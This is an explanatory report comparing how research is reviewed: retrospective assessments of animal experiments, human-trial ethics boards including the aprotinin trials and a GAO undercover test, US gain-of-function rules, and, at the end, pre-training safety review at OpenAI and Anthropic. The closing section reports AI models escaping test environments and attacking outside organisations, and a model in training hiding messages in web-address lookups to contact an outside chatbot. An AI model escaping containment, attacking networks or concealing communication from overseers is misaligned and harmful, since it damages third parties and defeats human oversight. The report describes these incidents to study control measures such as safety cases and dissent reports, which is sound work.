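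The scientist who predicted the benefit therefore also supplies most of the evidence on whether it occurred. The inspector can ask for more information, but outsiders can do little to check the result, because the published version does not name the scientist or the institution and so is hard to match to the project's papers.

For the Animals in Science Committee's *Non-Technical Summaries and Retrospective Assessments Review* (2025), members compared a sample of assessments with the full licences. They selected 15, but two had not been published. One was more than a year late, and the holder of the other licence had lost it and never submitted an assessment.

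Of the remaining 13, some gave frank accounts of what the animals had gone through, while others left out major harms. One gave the number of animals that had suffered severely but did not describe what had happened to them, except to call the drug "toxic". Four did not deal adequately with the 3Rs. The better ones contained information other laboratories could use. One team had kept slices of human lung tissue alive for five days to study infections, and had shared the method with tuberculosis researchers who would otherwise have needed animals.

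British law requires an assessment to cover whether the project achieved its objectives, which is a lower standard than bringing the expected benefit. A team that set out to test a stroke drug on 80 mice achieves its objective by completing the test, even if nobody reads the result. The Northern Irish guidance also covers benefits, but most licences last no more than five years, which is usually too short for a discovery to reach patients.

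An example from Italy also suggests that achieving objectives is an easy test to pass. *Activities of the Animal Welfare Body at the Istituto Zooprofilattico Sperimentale* reports 11 assessments, none required by law, of mild or moderate projects at one institute. All 11 projects had achieved their main objectives, used the number of animals requested and caused harm of the expected severity. If each project had had an 80% chance of going to plan, all 11 would have done so only about one time in twelve, though these may have been well-planned, routine projects.

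### Whether assessments change later approvals

Nobody appears to have measured whether retrospective assessments change later decisions. The assessments could change them, because a committee that learns an operation caused more pain than expected can ask the next applicant for better pain relief. *Developing Recommendations for Cumulative Endpoints and Lifetime Use for Research Animals* argues this, but adds that assessments rarely cover practical problems such as repeated needle sticks, injuries from fighting or infections caused by poor technique.

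One of the 13 British assessments comes closest to evidence. It describes a new model of pneumonia that, according to the Animals in Science Committee, now guides further research and licence applications. This is only one case, and it shows a scientist changing their own plans rather than a reviewer reaching a different decision.

The timing makes an assessment less likely to influence a follow-on project. In Northern Ireland an assessment is normally due when the licence expires, and publication follows within about three months. A laboratory that wants to continue without a break needs its next licence before the old one expires, so the inspector may have to decide on the new project before finishing the report on the old one. The local review body is better able to use the findings, because it sees the licence holder's information several months before the licence expires.

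Access is also a problem in the UK and the EU. EU member states can decide whether to update a project's public summary after the work ends, according to *Toward Transparency on Animal Experimentation in Switzerland*. In Britain, the Home Office files assessments by the year it granted the licence, as on its page *Non-technical summaries granted in 2025* (2025). A scientist or local committee that wants to know how a particular operation turned out elsewhere may have to search through many documents.

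The Animals in Science Committee asked people inside and outside animal research whether every project should have an assessment. About a third of the 52 respondents from the sector were in favour, as were six of the eight from outside it. Some of those from outside thought assessments could hold scientists to account for exaggerated claims of benefit. The committee decided against a legal requirement because of the extra work, but recommended that local bodies review every project when it ends. It also suggested that they consider how to apply the lessons to new licences.

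The minister replied in April 2026, agreeing that from 2027 the regulator's audits will check whether institutions have completed their assessments (Hanson, 2026, *Non-technical summaries and retrospective assessments*). The Home Office will also test by March 2027 whether a searchable database is feasible. It postponed decisions on separate guidance and better training for those who write assessments so it can consider them alongside a wider review of the application form. None of the measures accepted so far would require inspectors to read earlier assessments before approving a similar project.

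## Ethics boards for human trials: repeated trials and an undercover test

A review committee should notice when earlier studies have already answered a question and should catch dangerous proposals. Research on animal committees has hardly tested whether they do either, but two episodes in research on people give some evidence. Doctors kept running trials of the drug aprotinin for years after its effect on bleeding was clear. In 2009, US government investigators revealed that an ethics board had approved a trial of a surgical product the investigators had made up.

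### Pooling trials one at a time

Surgeons gave aprotinin to reduce bleeding, mainly in heart operations. By 2005 researchers had published 64 controlled trials of it. Dean Fergusson and colleagues combined the results in a cumulative meta-analysis, which shows when the evidence for a treatment became convincing.

An ordinary meta-analysis combines all the trials of a treatment at once. A cumulative meta-analysis adds them in order of publication and recalculates after each one, giving more weight to more informative trials. Each calculation produces an estimate of the effect and a range of plausible values around it. The range narrows as the number of patients grows, and once it consistently excludes zero, there is little doubt that the treatment has an effect.

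In the invented example below, every trial gives 30 patients the drug and 30 a placebo. In every trial, 60% of the placebo group and 50% of the drug group need a blood transfusion.

| Trials combined | Patients | Plausible reduction in patients needing blood (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −15 to 35 |
| 4 | 240 | −3 to 23 |
| 12 | 720 | 3 to 17 |
| 64 | 3,840 | 7 to 13 |

No single trial of this size could show that the drug works, but twelve combined can. Another 52 make the estimate more precise without changing the conclusion. Real trials vary more than these, and recalculating after each one raises the chance of a false positive, so a committee should want a result that holds up as more trials are added.

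According to a *Lancet* editorial described in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* (Rosén, 2009), aprotinin's effect on bleeding was established in 1992, after the twelfth trial. Another 52 trials followed. Rosén also lists the sizes of the aprotinin studies in another review, which covers a somewhat different set. The 47 studies in that list published from 1993 onwards enrolled about 6,100 patients. Some must have been under way before the effect was established, but 24 of the 47, with about 3,100 patients, were published in 1998 or later.

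Like aprotinin, tranexamic acid reduces bleeding and was tested in a long series of small trials. *Effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding* counts 129 randomised trials of the drug, half of them with 60 patients or fewer.

### What the later trials cited

Researchers running the later aprotinin trials seem to have known little about the earlier ones. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* summarises the 2005 analysis, which found that the share of relevant earlier trials cited peaked at 33% and fell to 10% in the most recent reports. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, and none cited the systematic reviews published in 1994 and 1997.

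The falling percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers may have cited as many trials as before. A report that cites five earlier trials has cited 33% of them when there are 15 and 10% when there are 50. Failing to cite a review is harder to excuse, since a single reference would have covered most of the evidence.

Testing Treatments holds ethics committees partly responsible, along with funders, universities, researchers and journals. We cannot tell from the citation counts what the committees knew, because an application may describe earlier work that the published paper leaves out. But if the applicants had not looked for earlier trials, a committee could have learned about them only by doing its own search.

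A search would also have needed care. The largest "trial" was probably a 1992 study of 1,784 patients, by far the biggest on Rosén's list. Rosén points out that it was not randomised, and its senior author later agreed that it would not count as randomised by current standards. If it was one of the first twelve, the evidence in 1992 was weaker than the number of trials suggests.

### The question the trials had not answered

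The early trials settled whether aprotinin reduced bleeding, but not whether it was safe. In 2008 a large trial called BART compared it with two other drugs that reduce bleeding. Patients on aprotinin were 53% more likely to die than patients on the other drugs, with a plausible range of 6% to 122%. The trial stopped early and the drug came off the market.

Rosén found that only 7 of 51 earlier randomised trials were designed to study deaths, and only 16 gave the length of follow-up. None was large enough to reliably detect an increase in deaths. About 2.5% of patients in the pooled studies died, and at that rate a trial would need roughly 6,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The 47 later studies enrolled about that many patients in total. Researchers could therefore have enrolled those patients in one large trial of deaths, with proper follow-up, instead of studying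 bleeding again.

David Henry, who led the review that Rosén criticises, replied that pooling trials is useful because it can examine events that no single trial was designed to study. He accepted that small trials may have under-reported deaths. His updated analysis found more deaths with aprotinin than with the alternatives, as BART had, but not more than with a placebo. Doctors have since started using aprotinin again. *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary artery bypass graft patients* found no significant difference in deaths, though in a small group of patients.

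A board that refused every new aprotinin trial after 1992 would therefore have been right about bleeding, but it might have blocked BART, the trial that found the extra deaths. It would have done better to ask each applicant what the new trial would add. Fergusson, whose analysis had exposed the repetition, was also the first author of BART. According to Henry, BART owed a lot to the earlier meta-analyses.

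### Rules on reviewing earlier evidence

US rules do not require an ethics board to ask for a systematic review. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) lists the main conditions for approval. Researchers must minimise the risks, obtain informed consent and protect privacy, and the risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. A board could use the last condition to refuse a trial whose question has already been answered, but the rules do not require anyone to give the board evidence of that.

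Some other rules go further. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, researchers should know the scientific literature thoroughly, though the code doesn't specify how they should search it. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, expects applicants to base a new trial on a review of the existing evidence. A funder is well placed to enforce this because it can refuse the money before anyone recruits a patient.

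US inspectors check whether boards comply with federal regulations, so their inspections do not measure how often boards look for an existing answer to a trial's question. Auditors could count the applications that cite a systematic review, but they would also need to check whether the review supports the trial, because an applicant can cite one whose findings weigh against it.

### The invented surgical product

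The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether ethics boards would catch a bad proposal. Between January 2008 and March 2009, its investigators set up a fictitious medical device company with a mailbox as its address. They invented Adhesiabloc, a product to help women heal after surgery, which resembled several of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) examples of high-risk devices. They forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, and left parts of the research plan vague.

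The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, which are separate from the organisations whose research they review. Coast IRB, in Colorado, asked them to simplify the consent form to the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old, and then approved the trial unanimously. It described the product in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Coast did not check this in the FDA's public database or ask to see the animal studies mentioned in the plan.

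The other two boards, Argus and Fox Commercial, refused to approve the plan. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and its manager later told the investigators she had worried about infection and sepsis. The other asked for a diagram of the surgical incisions, and one of its members said the plan contained no evidence that the product was safe to put in the body. He called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators could not answer the boards' questions and withdrew the application.

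Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that the trial had looked low-risk, and that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials. He had a point about credentials, since none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. But his defence does not explain why Coast, unlike the other two boards, did not ask for evidence of safety.

### Coast's record and closure

According to figures presented at a congressional hearing on the test, Coast had reviewed 356 proposals in five years and rejected one. Its revenue more than doubled from 2004 to 2008, reaching $9.3 million. Coast's approval rate does not prove that its reviews were weak, but the only change it required to the Adhesiabloc plan was to the consent form, even though the main problem was the product's safety.

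The FDA had already sent Coast a warning letter about its review process in March 2008, according to The Scientist's *FDA censures lax IRB* (2009). After the hearing it sent another, which accused the company of failing to ensure that researchers minimised the risks to participants. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to stop enrolment in existing ones. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

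### How much three boards can show

One approval from three boards is too little evidence to estimate how often boards approve a bad proposal. Even if the investigators had picked the boards at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. If 20 of 60 boards had approved the plan, the range would have been about 22% to 47%.

The testers searched online for independent boards and, rather than picking at random, chose three with less burdensome initial paperwork than others. Such boards may be less careful than average, although two of the three did well. The test included no university board, so it could not show whether independent boards were worse than university ones.

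The false FDA clearance made the test harder because boards had to discover that the device had never been cleared, which they would not have to do with an honest applicant. A board could therefore fail this test and still be good at weighing risks that an applicant discloses. GAO also did not verify what the two boards that refused said about the health risks, and had no independent medical assessment to compare it with. Their judgement is plausible, though, because the product matched the FDA's examples of high-risk devices.

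The undercover test proved that a dangerous-looking proposal could be approved, and that the outcome depended on which board the applicant sent it to. In the 2001 study of US animal committees, psychologists had also found that the outcome depended on which committee reviewed the proposal. In the undercover test, however, the applicant could choose the board.

### When applicants choose and pay the board

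An independent board is paid by the companies whose research it reviews. If it refuses a trial or takes too long, the company can take its next trial to another board. Participants don't pay the board, and one who is harmed may never know which board approved the trial. The board therefore has a financial reason to approve trials quickly, even if every member wants to be careful.

A board's occasional mistakes are more serious when a company can choose among several boards. Suppose each board has a two-thirds chance of catching a bad proposal and does not know about earlier refusals. A company that tries three boards has a 70% chance of at least one approval (1 − (2/3)³). If each board catches 90% of bad proposals, the chance is still 27%. These figures assume that the boards make mistakes independently and that the company does not improve the proposal after a refusal.

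GAO also set up a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!" Five real companies enquired, and a sixth sent the plan for a new site in a trial of invasive surgery. Because the trial was privately funded and did not involve a product regulated by the FDA, the fake board could have approved the site without registering with any federal agency. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the board without checking whether it existed. HHS said that three employees handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month.

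Independent boards reviewed 48% of US research on experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or about 44% of all such research. With private-equity backing, both grew by buying smaller boards. These mergers leave a refused applicant fewer other boards to try, but a weakness at either company could affect a large share of US drug trials.

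Independent boards may be faster for reasons other than carelessness. In GAO's small sample, two of them took about three weeks from application to approval, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards based in hospitals, universities or similar institutions. Independent boards often meet weekly, pay their members and employ more staff, while most members of university boards are volunteers with other jobs. Universities also have a conflict of interest because they receive money for the research their boards approve. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, 25% of academic board members who reported a conflict of interest had voted on a study affected by that conflict.

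Most of the boards GAO interviewed had measures against such pressure. Some independent boards bar members from owning shares in the company and keep sales staff out of meetings. But experts told GAO there was no good evidence that these practices lead to more ethical decisions. Senator Warren's office (2023) said private-equity takeovers had made conflicts of interest worse. GAO's evidence was more mixed. Most of its experts worried about the profit motive, but some also said the investors had improved training and staffing.

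### Does anyone measure whether boards protect people?

GAO concluded in 2023 that the US government did not know how well ethics boards protect participants. The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, oversee about 2,300 boards in the United States. Both check whether boards follow the rules, but neither had assessed whether the boards' reviews reduce harm.

OHRP rarely checked even compliance, completing about seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. The FDA averaged 133 a year and found serious violations in 4% of them, or 7% for independent boards. OHRP found violations in 52% of its routine inspections, but it carried out only 29 of these and also counted less serious violations. The most common problems in the FDA's letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures, and a board can avoid both and still make bad decisions.

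An ethics board's effectiveness is hard to measure because nobody has a validated test for it. The sponsor, the researchers and the hospital also protect participants, so a low injury rate may have little to do with the board. GAO suggested several indirect methods, including peer audits of meetings, surveys of participants and mock research plans like the one it had used in 2009. It said none had yet been widely studied or adopted.

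HHS accepted a recommendation to bring experts together to examine such methods and to adopt them where appropriate. Its advisory committee held two public meetings in 2023, and in October 2024 a panel discussed four approaches. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new way to measure effectiveness.

In 2024 the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. In December 2025, OHRP was still developing a new way to choose which boards to inspect, and said staff cuts would affect its progress.

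## US review of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The main danger of making a virus spread more easily is that it might escape and kill people who had nothing to do with the research. Ethics boards can ask whether volunteers have consented to a risk, and animal committees can ask for better pain relief, but neither safeguard addresses this danger. Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research because they give a pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) a new ability. The US government has rewritten its rules for these experiments several times since 2011, but scientists still disagree greatly about how large the risk is.

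### The bird flu experiments of 2011

The H5N1 strain of bird flu seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two teams funded by the NIH wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic. They used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. Both teams hoped that knowing the dangerous mutations would help health officials spot a threatening virus in birds.

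Grant reviewers had judged the science and local biosafety reviewers the containment, but no committee had to decide whether the knowledge was worth the risk of a pandemic. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against this research for years, claims in *The Fauci factor* that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits. He is right that the government commissioned its large study of the risks only after the controversy had begun.

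When the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, because someone might use those details to cause a pandemic. The teams had already made the viruses, so the board could only try to limit who learned how to make them.

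In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full. Fouchier had made clear that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, which made it look less dangerous. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help with monitoring bird flu, and the government had found no practical way to share the details only with selected scientists.

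Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the work, argued that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. Even if he was right, a reviewer still needs to compare the risk an experiment adds with the natural risk it removes by helping people prepare. If the results do not help anyone prepare, even a small added risk is too much.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

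Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments in January 2012 and ended the halt a year later. The following month, the US government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous agents, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In the summer of 2014, accidents at federal laboratories raised new doubts. Staff at one laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and another laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

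In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The NIH had to decide which projects the pause covered. It identified about 20 and later let roughly half of them continue.

It lasted until December 2017, when HHS, the NIH's parent department, adopted a permanent framework for the projects it funds. The process had four steps:

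1. Scientific reviewers found that a proposal deserved funding.
2. The funding agency, usually the NIH, decided whether the work was reasonably likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". If so, it referred the project to HHS.
3. An HHS review group of federal officials, with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, law and ethics, assessed the project.
4. The funding agency considered the group's advice and made the final decision.

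The group had eight criteria. The research had to be scientifically sound and ethically justifiable, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. The potential benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. The laboratory had to be able to work safely, the results had to be communicated responsibly, and the funding had to be of a type that allowed continued oversight. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms-control group's scientific panel, called these principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

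The framework therefore included a harm–benefit analysis and a necessity test, which an experiment would fail if researchers could learn the same thing from a virus that cannot reproduce.

### Three referrals in five years

The NIH had referred only three projects by early 2023. The group approved at least two of them, one from each of the laboratories behind the 2011 experiments. The public learned of those approvals in February 2019 from a report in *Science*, because HHS had not announced them.

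There may have been only three referrals because very few scientists proposed such experiments, or because funders seldom recognised them. The only way to find out would be to reread the projects that the NIH did not refer. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that HHS had not explained what the framework meant by "reasonably anticipated", its phrase for likely outcomes. Two officials could therefore read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it.

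A referral system can fail even if its final committee is excellent. If funders recognise 30% of dangerous proposals and the committee stops every one it sees, 70% still get through. Raising the funders' recognition rate to 60% would double the number stopped.

### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, compared with none for Omicron and all for the original strain.

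The hybrid's 80% death rate in mice does not predict its death rate in people. The mice carried a human gene that made them extremely vulnerable, and the original strain killed 100% of them but only a small share of the people who caught it. The groups of mice were also small, so the difference between 80% and 100% is weak evidence that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original.

The university's biosafety committee and Boston's health commission had approved the work, but HHS had not reviewed it. An NIH official said the team had not told NIH about the experiment. The university replied that it did not have to tell NIH, because it had paid for the experiment itself and had used NIH grants only to develop some of the tools.

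The dispute exposed three limits on the framework's scope:

- **Funding.** The framework covered research that HHS paid for. A university could do the same experiment with its own money.
- **Choice of virus.** The framework covered pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly lethal. It was unclear whether the COVID-19 virus qualified, since it kills a low percentage of the people it infects.
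- **Comparison.** The hybrid was deadlier to mice than Omicron but apparently less deadly than the original strain. Critics compared it with Omicron and said it was an enhanced virus, while the university compared it with the original and said it was not.

The biosecurity board was already considering the second limit. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that its draft proposals would widen review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, because a virus with a low rate can still kill millions if it spreads widely enough. The board had begun this work in January 2020 but paused it during the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023).

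### How a tenfold error reverses the verdict

In the mouse study of a stroke drug, only the benefit was hard to predict. With an enhanced virus, a committee has to guess the harm as well. A reviewer could start with two formulas:

expected deaths = chance that the project starts a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

expected lives saved = chance of a similar natural pandemic while the results are useful × chance that the results help × lives saved if they do

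The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory pandemic would kill 10 million people. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a similar natural pandemic, and a 1% chance that the experiment's results would help in that pandemic, saving 300,000 lives. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.01 × 300,000, or 300 lives.

| Chance that the project starts a pandemic | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Verdict |
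|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 300 | Approve |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300 | Approve |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | Refuse |

The experiment's expected benefits equal its expected harms if the chance of harm is 3 in 100,000. A reviewer who accepts the middle row's estimate would approve the experiment, but would have to refuse if the true chance were ten times higher, even though most people would see both chances as tiny.

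Errors of this size are easy to make because the estimate multiplies several guesses. For example, there might be a 1 in 500 chance that a worker catches the virus, a 1 in 20 chance that the worker infects others, and a 1 in 10 chance that health officials fail to contain the outbreak, which gives a combined chance of 1 in 100,000. If each true chance is three times the guess, the combined chance is 27 times higher, and the expected number of deaths rises from 100 to 2,700.

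Reviewers can't quickly correct the estimate from experience either. To be 95% confident that a project's chance of causing a pandemic is below 1 in 10,000, they would need to see about 30,000 similar projects without a pandemic. At 100 projects a year, that would take 300 years. They can learn faster by counting infected workers and equipment failures, which happen more often, but they would still have to guess how often such accidents lead to a pandemic.

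The example also shows why a safer alternative matters. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the experiment saves a net 200 lives on average. A method with no pandemic risk that provided 80% of the benefit would save 240, so it would be better even though the original experiment passes the harm–benefit test.

Expected harm leaves out some things that a reviewer might care about. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths has the same expected harm as 100 certain deaths, but some people would accept only one of them. The calculation also leaves out deliberate misuse of the published results, which good containment cannot prevent. And a committee that judges projects one at a time may overlook their combined risk. If 100 projects each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 1,000.

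### Published estimates of the risk

Published estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of ten. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used past infections in high-containment laboratories to estimate the risk of work on highly virulent, transmissible flu. They put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Allowing for different possible death tolls, this came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

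Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory. He argued that general accident rates did not apply to a purpose-built facility with trained and vaccinated staff, and calculated that an infection would spread beyond a worker less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. They answered that the evidence did not support the claim that safety measures reduce risk by so much.

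Both sides had a reasonable starting point. A general accident rate may exaggerate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory, but an estimate that multiplies the benefits of many precautions may leave out a failure that defeats several of them at once. For example, a worker who fails to notice a torn glove may also fail to report an infection. Fouchier had an interest in the outcome, and Lipsitch was campaigning for tighter rules. With the invented benefit of 300 lives and a pandemic that kills 10 million, Fouchier's figure would favour approval, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's entire range would favour refusal.

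### The cost of broad review

Many virologists think that broad rules cover useful experiments with little pandemic risk. For example, to find out whether a new drug will keep working, a laboratory may grow a virus in the presence of the drug and see which mutations let the virus survive. This makes a resistant virus, but doctors also learn about resistance before patients depend on the drug.

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about half of the 40 US projects suspended in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that scientists complained about the suspension of antibody studies that had no direct connection with pathogens. These examples suggest that the screening was too broad, although drug-resistant tuberculosis can be very hard to treat and some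 of the projects may have deserved a closer look.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that shutting down broad categories of research will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. One of its officials told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Safer facilities would reduce the risk of accidents but would not prevent people from deliberately misusing published methods.

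### Funders as judges of their own projects

Critics also complain that the people who decided whether a project needed special review worked for the agency that wanted to fund it. Even the 2017 review group belonged to the NIH's parent department.

In December 2011, before either H5N1 paper was published, the director of the NIH and two colleagues, including Fauci, defended the research in a newspaper article that called it a flu risk worth taking. They may have been right, but an official who has publicly defended a project is badly placed to judge its risks. More broadly, critics say that successive rules failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments (Reason, 2025).

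A funder knows the science and, as with clinical trials, can withhold money. A separate committee could recruit its own experts, and would have the same power if the funder had to wait for its approval. But independence would not help much if the funder still chose which projects the committee reviewed.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House announced rules to replace the 2017 framework and the older policies on research that could help someone make a weapon. The new rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They also covered threats to animals and crops, and research on extinct pathogens would face the closest scrutiny.

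Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old rules but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Without that information, outsiders cannot check how reviewers apply the criteria.

The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain countries, suspend other such work and prepare a new policy. In June the NIH told researchers how it would apply the order, using a list of seven outcomes such as making a pathogen easier to spread or reviving an extinct one. The White House missed its deadlines for the new policy, and the suspension continued for more than a year without a permanent system of review.

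### What is in force in late 2026

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy with a ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes. It applies to any biological agent that can cause disease or other serious damage, so a low fatality rate no longer excludes a virus. It also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

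Research that might produce one of these outcomes can get funding after review. The scientist must first judge whether the definition applies and confirm the answer in writing. If it may apply, the scientist and an institutional committee with at least five expert members assess the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. The funder checks the declaration and sends the project to a new independent body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The funder makes the final decision.

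The new body partly addresses the complaint about funders, and may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project needs no review. The funder's own reading is still the main check on the rest. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which also gives them a strong reason to be cautious. This caution may improve reporting, but it may also lead them to refer harmless projects for review or abandon useful ones.

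The policy also changes what reviewers must decide. In 2017 a project could create a more dangerous virus if the benefits justified the risk and no safer method would work. The new body must instead check that a project does not fall under the ban. Applicants still have to submit a risk–benefit assessment, but the policy does not require them to show that there is no safer alternative. The new body will write its own criteria and could restore that requirement.

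In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and says it would cover the H5N1 experiments. The Boston experiment is a harder case. Even if the university paid for such an experiment itself, it would now have to evaluate the work and report it if it might meet the definition. But the funding ban would not apply in that case, and the independent body reviews only projects seeking federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would need new legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational work, such as designing a virus on a computer, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part.

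SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who supports tighter control, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Much depends on how agencies interpret phrases such as "substantial risk". One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The NIH notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, 17 November, and keeps flagged projects paused until the NIH has set its own requirements.

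In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still showed the pause in force and included no NIH guidance on the new policy. The ban had therefore replaced the earlier rules, but researchers with suspended projects were waiting for the review that could let them resume.

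## Review of training runs inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, decide for themselves whether to train a more capable AI model. OpenAI's safety rules used to focus on whether to release a finished model. After its models attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring approval for training too, and both companies have since paused or delayed some training. But the people who approve a training run work for the company that wants it, and they seem to consider only whether the run is safe enough.

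### Why review before release comes too late

OpenAI's main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have two danger levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before release for both levels, but during development only for Critical models. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and management made the decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still applied the company's risk assessment to released models, and only "in some cases" to models used internally.

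Reviewing a model just before release suits dangers that come from users. A model that could help a terrorist make a weapon cannot do so until the terrorist has access to it. But a model that can run programs and send messages over a network can do damage while the company is still training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pre-release review would have come too late to prevent this.

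Reviewing a run before it starts is harder, because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. As with an altered virus, the reviewer has to guess both the harm and the benefit. But a company can train a model in stages, which is not possible in many experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it based on its scores. The company can save a copy of the model every few days, test it, and decide whether to continue.

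### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, meaning one whose model is likely to be among the most capable in existence. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI training and accepts that it will be difficult to match the rigor of those industries.

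The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the procedure would work:

1. The company prepares a safety case, which explains how it will discourage unwanted behaviour during training, keep the model contained and monitor what it does.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent report.
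4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
5. The senior leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Both count in that leader's performance appraisal.
6. If anyone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

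Suppose the company wants to train a model to find security flaws by letting it attack practice networks. In its safety case, the company argues that the model cannot reach any real network. The dissent report's author notices that the practice computers can still look up web addresses, and that a clever model could hide messages in those lookups. The training team must then close the gap or explain why it does not matter. OpenAI had a gap of this kind in September 2026, when a model in training used such lookups to contact an outside chatbot.

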